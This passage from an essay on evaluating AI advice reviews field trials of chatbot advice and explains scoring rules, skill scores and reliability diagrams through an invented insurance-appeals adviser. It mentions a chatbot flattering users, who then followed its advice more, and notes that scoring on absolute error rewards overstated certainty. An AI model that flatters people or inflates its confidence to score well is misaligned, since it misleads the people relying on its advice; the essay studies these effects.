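In the clinics, a professional stood between the AI and the patient. In the British trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues, participants talked directly to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied the model's instructions, so that some versions gave more specific advice, some put more emphasis on safety, and some had information about the person. The control group talked about hobbies.

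Right after the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it would be to them and to others, and whether they intended to follow it. They also repeated a long set of questions about mood, sleep, anxiety and general well-being that they had answered before the conversation. About 95% of them returned two to three weeks later and answered the questions again.

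People who said immediately after getting the advice that they intended to follow it were much more likely to report later that they had. They were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Once the researchers took these ratings into account together, the scores for concreteness, safety and value had no detectable relationship with following the advice. Those scores may still be informative, because people presumably intend to follow advice they think is valuable, and the statistical model can't fully separate intention from perceived value.

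Most of the advised group followed the advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being differed little from the control group's. The estimated difference on the researchers' combined score was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Immediately after the conversation, the advised group had scored slightly lower, by 0.09, perhaps because discussing a problem is less pleasant than discussing a hobby.

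The follow-up survey also included the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their measured well-being had also improved more. A company that surveyed only its own users would probably take this as proof that the advice worked.

But the control group showed the same pattern. The chatbot had also offered suggestions about hobbies, and about 60% of the control group reported following them. They also rated the advice about a point higher than those who ignored it, and their well-being improved by at least as much. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion lifts people's mood a little, or people who are already getting their lives in order are more likely to act. Either way, a rating collected three weeks later still doesn't measure what the advice achieved.

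The researchers also graded the advice for safety, using a model trained on ratings from clinicians, career coaches and counsellors. After checking the replies it flagged, they estimated that 0.09% of the AI's messages might have contained harmful advice. This is consistent with the later results, where depression and anxiety worsened at similar rates in all groups. But those results are a weak test of the safety grades, because the system replaced each flagged message before anyone saw it, so the trial couldn't show whether the rejected advice would have done harm.

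In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. Flattery may have contributed, but the researchers hadn't varied it themselves, so they couldn't tell whether it caused the difference.

Well-being is also an insensitive measure of how good much of this advice is. Someone who is told to update their CV may do it well and still feel the same three weeks later, before they have had a job interview. Participants had one short conversation each, mostly about problems that were not very severe, and self-reported whether they had followed the advice. The trial is good evidence that one such conversation has no large average effect on how people feel within a few weeks, but it doesn't show whether the career advice was good.

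### The same advice in different businesses

Revenue and profit are more obvious measures of success for a business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment that used these measures with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who ran farms, food stalls, clothing shops and similar businesses. The researchers gave 322 of them access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other 318 links to ordinary business training guides. Both groups reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the experiment and four afterwards, in the autumn of 2023.

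The team had already used immediate feedback to develop the adviser. They asked Kenyan entrepreneurs whether its answers were clear, relevant and practical, and revised its instructions over several months. The finished version offered three to five strategies for each question, and the user could type a number to get more detail on one.

On average, the researchers detected no effect on revenue or profit. Average monthly profit among businesses with the AI rose 37%, from about 19,000 shillings before the experiment to 26,000 afterwards. Without a control group, the researchers could easily have attributed that increase to the AI. But profit in the control group also rose, by 28%, and profits varied so much between businesses that the gap could well be due to chance.

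The results looked different when the researchers divided the businesses by how well they had been doing beforehand. Access to the AI made the weaker half perform nearly 10% worse than similar businesses without it, while the stronger half may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is firmer. After correcting for testing several effects at once, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) was 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports the gain in its summary without mentioning this uncertainty.

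The weaker and stronger businesses asked the AI about similar topics and received similar advice, but they acted on it differently. Among the weaker businesses, 41% of those without the AI reported trying discounts or advertising, and access to the AI raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Access had no clear effect on the share among the stronger businesses. A discount is easy to arrange, but it cuts the income from each sale and won't save a shop whose real problem is its location or stock.

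The stronger businesses more often picked suggestions that suited their circumstances. One cyber café owner added a small salon and got advice on keeping the power on during blackouts. The adviser's long lists probably included some suggestions that suited the business and some that didn't, and the entrepreneur had to know which to take.

This is a problem for any grade based only on the text of the answer. An expert or a judge model that reads "offer a discount to regular customers" has to give it one score, although the advice may help one shop and hurt another. A rater who knew the particular business well might do better. The result fits the definition of value that Wolczynski and her co-authors proposed, in which an adviser's worth depends on the recipient's decisions.

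In the later surveys, the entrepreneurs rated the quality of the advice they had received in the past month, and how relevant and up to date it was. Otis and colleagues found no consistent difference in these ratings between those with the AI and those without it, in either half of the sample. Even the owners whose businesses were suffering didn't rate their advice noticeably lower. But the questions covered advice from every source, including friends and suppliers, so the ratings might not have shown a change in opinion about the AI in particular.

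The experiment has other limitations. The owners reported their own revenue and profit, which are hard to recall accurately in a small cash business. The experiment measured the effect of access to the AI, but more than a tenth of the owners with access never asked it a question. The follow-up lasted about two and a half months, so an investment that takes a year to pay off would have counted as a loss. Even so, randomisation makes the comparison between similar businesses fair, and the weaker owners' ratings probably could not have revealed the damage.

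### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) examined one kind of advice, ideas for research on language models. Human experts wrote some of the ideas and AI generated the others. In earlier work, expert reviewers who read only the proposals had rated the AI's ideas as more novel. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on average, and wrote up the results as a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

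When reviewers scored finished papers instead of proposals, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's early lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With a finished paper, reviewers can look at the results instead of guessing whether the method will work, and can notice practical problems that weren't addressed in the proposal.

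The later "outcome" here is still a review, though a much better informed one because the experiments had been done. Nobody waited to see whether other researchers could repeat the findings or use them. The comparison is also small, with 43 projects, and each project's success depended partly on who carried it out. The study is good evidence that experts change their minds about ideas after seeing them tried, but it doesn't show which ideas were valuable in the long run.

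The four studies differ in what they counted as an outcome, and so in what they can tell us about ratings:

| Study | Immediate grade | Later outcome | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | Physicians preferred the notes written with AI; patients were equally satisfied | Treatment failure within 14 days: no significant difference | A halving of failures is unlikely; a modest benefit is possible |
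| Luettgau and colleagues | Users rated the advice and said whether they would follow it | Well-being after 2–3 weeks: same as the control group | Intentions predict actions; acting on the advice brought no extra benefit on average |
| Otis and colleagues | Owners rated all the business advice they received; no consistent difference | Revenue and profit: no detectable average effect, with losses for weaker businesses and possible gains for stronger ones | Similar advice can have opposite effects on different people |
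| Si, Hashimoto and Yang | Experts scored the proposals | Experts scored the finished papers | Expert opinion changes once the work is done; long-run value remains unknown |

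## How is a probability scored once the outcome is known?

A forecast is the easiest part of advice to grade, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Measuring the share of forecasts that came true isn't enough, as meteorologists learned in 1884.

### Finley's tornadoes

That spring, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. For each district he stated whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, and he counted these statements as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranges the results like this:

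| Finley's forecast | Tornado | No tornado | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| All | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado predictions were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

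Yet Finley's forecasts were more useful. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings, compared with a base rate of 1.8%, so a warning meant about 15 times the usual danger. The hit rate doesn't reflect this, because even after a warning a tornado was less likely than not, so a forecaster would get the most hits by never warning. A hit rate means little without the base rate, and it can rank a useless forecaster above a useful one.

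Gilbert suggested subtracting the hits that luck would produce. A hundred warnings issued at random would have caught about 1.8 tornadoes, and with these removed he gave Finley 0.216 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of (54.9%) and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he had raised a false alarm (2.6%), which gave 0.523. The "never" forecaster gets zero on both measures. A third critic, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, arrived at 0.142. All three used the same table but disagreed about how to count false alarms.

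Part of Finley's trouble was that his forecasts could only be yes or no, so he couldn't express a 28% risk, which is far above normal but still well short of likely.

### Why absolute error rewards exaggeration

Probabilities solve that problem but create another, because a forecaster can choose them to suit the scoring system. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained of "hedging" and "playing the system". Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to choose forecasts this way.

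Statisticians now call such a score proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

Absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), sounds fair but fails this test. Suppose a forecaster believes that an appeal has a 70% chance of success. We can compare the errors to expect from two answers:

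saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

saying 100%: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

Under absolute error, the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, show why this always happens. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q expects an absolute error of p + q(1 − 2p). For a given p, this is a straight line in q, so the expected error is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. The forecaster minimizes it by reporting 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever p is below. If developers trained the insurance adviser on absolute error, they would get more of the overstated odds they were trying to avoid.

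The hit rate has a different weakness. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 70% chance can't improve their expected score by favoring the less likely result, but they get the same score for reporting 51% or 99% as for reporting 70%.

### The Brier score

Brier's solution was to square the error. For a forecaster who believes p and says q,

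expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when the forecaster says p and positive for any other answer, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

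This proof shows that forecasters expect their best score when they report their true beliefs, though those beliefs may be badly informed. It also shows that even a perfect forecaster should expect a score above zero when the event is uncertain, because the p(1 − p) term remains.

It is easy to lose propriety by accident. Kučinskas and his co-authors work on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with human forecasters. They found that readers struggled with Brier scores, which are in squared units, and introduced a friendlier version:

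Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who always says 50% scores 50%. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index must be strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but they withdrew the claim after readers objected. With a single question, the square root cancels the squaring and leaves absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. This effect shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best answer is already very close to 70%, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions.

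### The logarithmic score

The other common choice depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

A lower score is again better. Gneiting and Raftery trace this score to *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952), which suggested a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. The score is proper because its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = p, the only point where the slope, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero.

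Both scores make honesty the best policy, but they treat a confident mistake very differently:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The row for 10% applies to a client who heard "90%" and lost, because the adviser gave losing a 10% chance. If the adviser had said 99%, the Brier score for that client would be about a fifth worse and the logarithmic score twice as bad. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a score based on logarithms. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that this score penalises mistakes at the extremes more severely than the Brier score does.

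The logarithmic score is probably better when small probabilities matter. Suppose a treatment has a 1% chance of a dangerous side effect and an adviser puts it at 0.01%, a hundred times too low. The expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001, while the expected logarithmic score worsens from 0.056 to 0.092. But if a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, their average logarithmic score becomes infinite, however good their other forecasts were. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) sensibly recommends reporting both scores, along with calibration. The choice also matters when developers use the scores as training rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on different proper rules ended up with different calibration.

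### Scoring the two hundred appeals

The invented insurance adviser gave 200 clients one of three probabilities. For each client we square the difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| Chance the AI gave | Winners | Losers | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 × 0.64 | 90 × 0.04 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 × 0.25 | 30 × 0.25 | 15 |
| 90% | 28 × 0.01 | 12 × 0.81 | 10 |

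The squared errors add up to 35, so the Brier score is 35/200 = 0.175. The 12 people who heard "90%" and lost make up 6% of the clients and account for 28% of the error.

The AI's rival, which tells everyone the base rate of 34%, has a Brier score of 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. A skill score expresses the AI's improvement as a share of the rival's error:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score) = 1 − 0.175/0.2244 = 0.22

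The AI has removed 22% of the error left by the base rate. A perfect forecaster would get 1, the base rate itself gets 0, and anyone who does worse than the base rate gets a negative number. (A reliability diagram can show how much of the remaining error comes from poor calibration.)

The same formula works with the logarithmic score. The AI scores 0.542 and the rival 0.641, so the AI's skill score is 0.15. If the AI had told its 40 most hopeful clients 99% instead of 90%, its Brier skill would fall from 0.22 to 0.18, but its logarithmic skill would fall to −0.04. It would still beat the base rate on the Brier score but do worse than the base rate on the logarithmic score.

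If we read Finley's "tornado" as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034. Someone who said 1.8% every time would have scored 0.018, which is much better, so Finley's skill is −0.90. Suppose he had instead said 28% when he saw danger and 0.9% when he didn't, the tornado frequencies that his own record would later show. His skill would then have been 0.14, with no better knowledge of the weather. Doolittle calculated the same figure by another route in the 1880s.

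Brier made a similar comparison with ten forecasts of rain. His original formula added the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so his scores are twice as large as modern ones. The forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Forecasting a long-run average of 20% every time would have scored 0.44. A base rate taken from the cases being scored is therefore slightly harder to beat than one taken from earlier data.

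Skill scores are not quite proper, even when they are calculated from a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a forecaster can sometimes gain a little by reporting a probability other than the one they believe, though for the Brier skill score the gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With 200 appeals the gain is too small to matter, but it would be unwise to reward an adviser for its skill score on five.

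### How the reference changes the verdict

Whether a skill of 0.22 is evidence that the AI understood something about the individual claims depends on what information the rival forecast used. Suppose the 100 clients the AI gave a 20% chance were all insured with one company, which paid 10 of their appeals, and the other 100 were insured with a second company, which paid 58. Someone who knew only these two rates could have told the first group 10% and the second group 58%.

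| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | The AI's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.2500 | 0.30 |
| 34% for everyone | 0.2244 | 0.22 |
| Each insurer's own rate | 0.1668 | −0.05 |

The AI's forecasts are the same in every row. A client who has no idea how often appeals succeed would learn something from them, but one who could look up the insurer's record would, on average, do slightly better using that figure alone. An evaluator should therefore choose as the reference whatever people would realistically use without the AI, and choose it before seeing the scores.

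Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that common measures can overstate the skill of weather forecasts for the same reason, when researchers pool places with different climates. They imagined two islands where forecasters can do no better than state the local odds, so the skill on each island should be zero. But when they simulated 40,000 days on each island and pooled the results, the skill score was positive, and it rose as they made one island warmer and the other colder. The forecasters got credit for knowing which island they were on. The remedy is to calculate the reference score separately for each group, as in the last row of the table for the two insurers.

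A dispute over ForecastBench in the summer of 2026 also depended on the choice of reference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* used superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) then rescored the half of the questions that came from prediction markets and similar sites, using the market price as the reference. That price is roughly the crowd's probability. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

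Both findings can be true, since the superforecasters didn't demonstrably beat the price either. The test was also hard, because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price forecasters saw in the question. A fairer comparison is between the benchmark's own basic models and the price they were shown. Without the market price, the models had a Brier Index of 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%. With it they scored 68.1, but copying the price in their instructions would have scored 70.9.

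### Why scores from different questions don't compare

A Brier score of 0.10 can be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b, and always predicts it, has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin tosses but 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so someone with no insight into rare events will easily get a lower, and therefore better, score than an expert on close elections.

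Mixing the two kinds of question doesn't solve the problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster answers every rare-event question perfectly but has no insight into the rest, and averages about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but lowers its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, even though the first was perfect on half the test, because the even-odds questions had more error to remove.

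These effects can be much larger than the differences between models. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) examined Brier scores from seven AI models. In its main dataset, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but if each model answered different questions, the differences in their scores would clearly reflect mostly the questions.

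The cleanest solution is to give every forecaster the same ones. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases. New AI models keep arriving, though, and people won't answer hundreds of fresh questions each time. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains:

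adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For market questions, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. For other questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how well all the forecasters did.

Such an adjustment is better than comparing raw scores, but the result must be read with care. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the AI systems have since been answering entirely different questions, so the comparison is an extrapolation. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the point is fair. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although none of their forecasts had changed. The index fell because newer questions had raised the average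 difficulty, which the formula adds to everyone's score.

### Scoring numbers and ranges

Some of what a client wants to know isn't a yes-or-no matter. She may ask how long the insurer will take, and a good answer spreads probability over many possible dates. The usual score for such an answer is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It turns the forecast into a long series of yes-or-no questions: will the decision arrive by day 1, by day 2, by day 3 and so on? It then adds up the Brier scores:

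CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − H(y))² dy

Here F(y) is the stated probability that the decision arrives by day y, and H(y) is 0 before the day it arrives and 1 from then on.

Suppose the adviser gives equal chances to a decision letter arriving on day 30, day 60 or day 90, and it arrives on day 60. Between days 30 and 60, the adviser had put the chance that the letter would already have arrived at 1/3, but it hadn't, so each day adds (1/3)², or 1/9, to the score. Between days 60 and 90, the adviser had put that chance at 2/3 and the letter had arrived, so the forecast was again off by 1/3 and each day adds 1/9. Over the 60 days, the score comes to 6.7. If the letter had arrived on day 90, the score would have been 16.7.

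These scores are in days, which makes them easier to understand than squared probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery also point out that for a forecaster who names a single day, the CRPS is the number of days by which the forecast was wrong. An adviser who said only "day 60" would score 0 if the letter came that day and 30 if it came on day 30 or day 90. If the three dates are equally likely, that adviser's score averages 20, while an adviser who gave each date a one-in-three chance averages 13.3.

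People often prefer a range, such as "between 30 and 90 days, with 80% confidence". Counting how often the ranges contain the answer is a poor way to score them, because an adviser could succeed by saying "between one day and ten years". Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that penalizes both width and misses. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the range. If the letter comes on day 70, the range of 30 to 90 days scores 60. If it comes on day 100, the score is 60 + 10 × 10 = 160. The multiplier is 2 divided by the allowed chance of a miss, so for a 90% range each day outside adds 20. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scores AI forecasts of numbers with a weighted version of this rule.

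An adviser that predicts yes-or-no outcomes well may still predict dates and amounts poorly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on events in a simulated world, found that some models with good Brier scores ranked lower on a version of the CRPS. A developer whose clients ask both whether they will win and how long it will take has to test the two kinds of prediction separately.

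## What does a reliability diagram reveal about an adviser?

A developer can't tell what to fix from a Brier score of 0.175 alone. The appeals adviser might be bad at distinguishing strong cases from weak ones, or it might sort them well but attach the wrong percentages. Wrong percentages are easy to correct once some outcomes are known, while better sorting usually takes more information or a better model. Forecasters separate these faults with a reliability diagram, which plots how often an event happened against the probability they had stated.

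### Plotting the two hundred appeals

To build the diagram, we group the cases that received the same or nearly the same probability and calculate how often the event happened in each group. We plot each group as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. A horizontal line marks the base rate.

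```
Share who won
100% |                                          .
 90% |                                      .
 80% |                                  .
 70% |                              .       O
 60% |                          .
 50% |                      O
 40% |                  .
 34% |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  base rate
 30% |              .
 20% |          .
 10% |      .   O
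  0% |  .
     +--------------------------------------------
        0%     20%         50%             90%
                 Chance the adviser gave
```

The circles show the adviser's three groups, and the dots mark the diagonal. The circle for 50% is on the diagonal, and the other two are below it because the adviser overstated those chances. The circles still rise from left to right. If they had all been on the base-rate line, the adviser's percentages would not have helped predict who would win.

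A client could ignore the adviser and assume the base rate of 34%. Whichever figure is closer to the group's actual frequency gets the better Brier score. For the people who heard "90%", the actual frequency was 70%, so the adviser was off by 20 points and the base rate by 36. The adviser's forecast was badly overstated but still better than the base rate. Some diagrams include a "no skill" line halfway between the diagonal and the base-rate line, where the two score equally well.

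A good diagram also displays the group sizes, usually as small bars along the bottom. Here they are 100, 60 and 40. The smallest group has the largest gap, so we should check whether chance could have produced it. The standard error of an observed share p among n people is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/40) = 0.072

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval around the observed 70% therefore runs from about 56% to 84%, well short of 90%.

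The error bars can also go around the diagonal, to mark how far the points of a perfectly calibrated adviser would stray by luck. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call these consistency bands and compare them to an ordinary significance test. For the 200 appeals they look like this:

| Chance the AI gave | People | Where 95% of results would fall if the AI were right | Actual result |
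|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 12–28% | 10% |
| 50% | 60 | 37–63% | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 81–99% | 70% |

If the true rate had been 90%, at least 12 people in a group of 40 would lose about once in 2,600 tries. The gap at 20% is less striking, but one that large in the same direction would occur by chance only about once in 175 tries. The perfect result at 50% may also be partly luck, since 60 people are too few to rule out a true rate of 40% or 60%.

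All of this assumes the appeals are independent. If an insurer had quietly tightened its rules in March, many clients would have lost for the same reason, and the real uncertainty would be larger than these bands show.

### How much of the error is miscalibration?

Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote up the Finley affair, found a way to put numbers on what the diagram displays. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) he split the Brier score into three parts:

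Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Let n be the number of cases and b the base rate. In group k there are n_k cases, the forecaster stated f_k, and the event happened with frequency o_k. Then

miscalibration = Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² / n

discrimination = Σ n_k (o_k − b)² / n

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Miscalibration is the average squared distance from the points to the diagonal, and discrimination is the average squared distance from the points to the base-rate line. Murphy called them "reliability" and "resolution". Uncertainty is the part the forecaster can't change.

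Comparing three forecasters makes the formula easier to believe, and Siegert (2017) derives it this way in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The first forecaster is the adviser as it stands. The second is the same adviser with its percentages corrected afterwards, so it tells the same groups 10%, 50% and 70%. The third tells everybody 34%.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
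|---|---|
| The adviser | 0.1750 |
| The adviser with corrected percentages | 0.1620 |
| 34% for everyone | 0.2244 |

Correcting the percentages would have saved 0.175 − 0.162 = 0.013, and that is the miscalibration. The corrected adviser beats the base rate by 0.2244 − 0.162 = 0.0624, and that is the discrimination. Murphy's formulas give the same numbers:

miscalibration = (100 × 0.10² + 60 × 0² + 40 × 0.20²) / 200 = 0.013

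discrimination = (100 × 0.24² + 60 × 0.16² + 40 × 0.36²) / 200 = 0.0624

Brier score = 0.013 − 0.0624 + 0.2244 = 0.175

Wrong percentages account for only about 7% of the adviser's error. Correcting them would have raised its skill score from 0.22 to 0.28. Even a gain of that size could matter to a client weighing a settlement.

Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, point out that forecasters can in principle always correct calibration statistically, but that this does not improve discrimination. Replacing "50%" with another number would not help this adviser pick out the 30 winners among the 60 people who received that forecast.

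The improvement of 0.013 is probably slightly too high, because we chose the corrected percentages after seeing these same 200 results. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the sample version of the formula generally overstates what recalibration could achieve. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser with the same three groups would show apparent miscalibration of 0.0025 on average by chance, about a fifth of what we found.

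### How the choice of groups changes the answer

Machine-learning researchers often reduce the diagram to a single number called expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |f_k − o_k| = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09

On average, then, the adviser's percentage was nine points away from the frequency in its group. This average is easier to understand than a squared error, but it depends on how the percentages are grouped. Our adviser uses only three percentages, so the groups are obvious. A real model might output 43%, 47% and 52%, and someone has to decide which of these to group together.

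Suppose that the adviser's "50%" was rounded, and that its log contains the original figures:

| Figure before rounding | People | Won | Share who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 55% | 30 | 12 | 40% |

If we put all 60 clients in one group, the average forecast is 50%, half of them won, and the ECE stays at 0.09. If we split them into two groups of 30, the average forecast in each is off by 15 points and the ECE rises to 0.135. It is hard to say which grouping is right. The wide group lets opposite errors cancel, but with only 30 clients in each narrow group, the standard error is about 9 points, so much of the extra error may be noise. An evaluator who picks the groups after seeing the results has some freedom to make the adviser look better or worse.

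Dimitriadis and colleagues sorted the probabilities from a rain forecast for Niamey, the capital of Niger, into nine, ten and eleven equally wide groups, and the three reliability diagrams looked drastically different. The diagram with ten groups has a sharp spike near 25%, which they treat as an artefact of groups with few forecasts.

Their alternative doesn't require choosing groups. It assumes only that the event shouldn't become rarer as the stated probability rises. The method, which statisticians call "pool adjacent violators", starts with each distinct forecast value as its own group, in ascending order. Wherever a group has a lower event frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two and uses their combined frequency, repeating this until the frequencies no longer fall.

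With the unrounded figures, the appeals adviser has four groups, at 20%, 45%, 55% and 90%, and their frequencies are 10%, 60%, 40% and 70%. The drop from 60% to 40% breaks the rule, so the procedure merges those two groups at 50%. The sequence is now 10%, 50%, 50%, 70%, which never falls, so the procedure stops. The finished diagram is flat between 45% and 55%. From these data, we have no reason to think that clients who were told 55% had a better chance than those who were told 45%.

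Any two evaluators who apply this method to the same forecasts will draw the same diagram. The method also gives a version of Murphy's formula in which neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. When an adviser uses a few fixed percentages and the observed frequencies rise steadily with them, as with our adviser's rounded figures, the results are identical to Murphy's. But the method assumes that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. If the adviser had ranked those 60 clients in reverse order, the diagram would show a flat stretch instead of a dip.

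Dimitriadis and colleagues applied it to four kinds of rain forecast for Niamey, using 86 forecasts of each kind from July to September 2016. The uncertainty, which is also the score for always forecasting the base rate, was 0.244.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Same model, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
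| Reference forecast based on past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model using data only | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one of the best systems in the world, yet its Brier score for rain in Niger was worse than the base rate's. The system was second best at discrimination, or telling wet days from dry ones, and its poor score came mostly from wrong percentages. With perfect relabelling it would have scored 0.200, better than any other forecast as issued. The corrected version in the table scored much worse than that, because the correction also reduced its discrimination somewhat. I would not read much into small differences from 86 forecasts, but the example is a good reason not to assume that a developer can remove miscalibration without losing discrimination.

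### When "20%" meant 5%

In one well-documented case, a forecaster's points may be off the diagonal because it wanted to please. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers the American broadcaster's online forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. The broadcaster gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. With that many cases, luck could explain a gap of about 1.5 percentage points at most.

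Forecasts between 40% and 90% were close to the diagonal, so the miscalibration was mainly at low probabilities. The "20%" forecasts even had negative skill. It rained after only 5.5% of them, so a constant forecast of 18%, the overall frequency of rain in the same-day cases, would have been slightly more accurate. Meteorologists call this tendency to overstate the chance of rain a "wet bias".

The popular explanation comes from the statistician Nate Silver, in an article that Curry (2012) excerpts in *the weatherman is not a moron*. People hardly mind when forecast rain doesn't come, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that with an unbiased rain forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". A survey of app users, *That's not what my app says*, supports part of this. Most respondents didn't consider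 a rain forecast inaccurate if they stayed dry but it rained nearby.

This audience rewards pessimism, whereas the insurance clients liked to hear that they would win. A developer who checks only optimistic forecasts could therefore miss the effects of approval.

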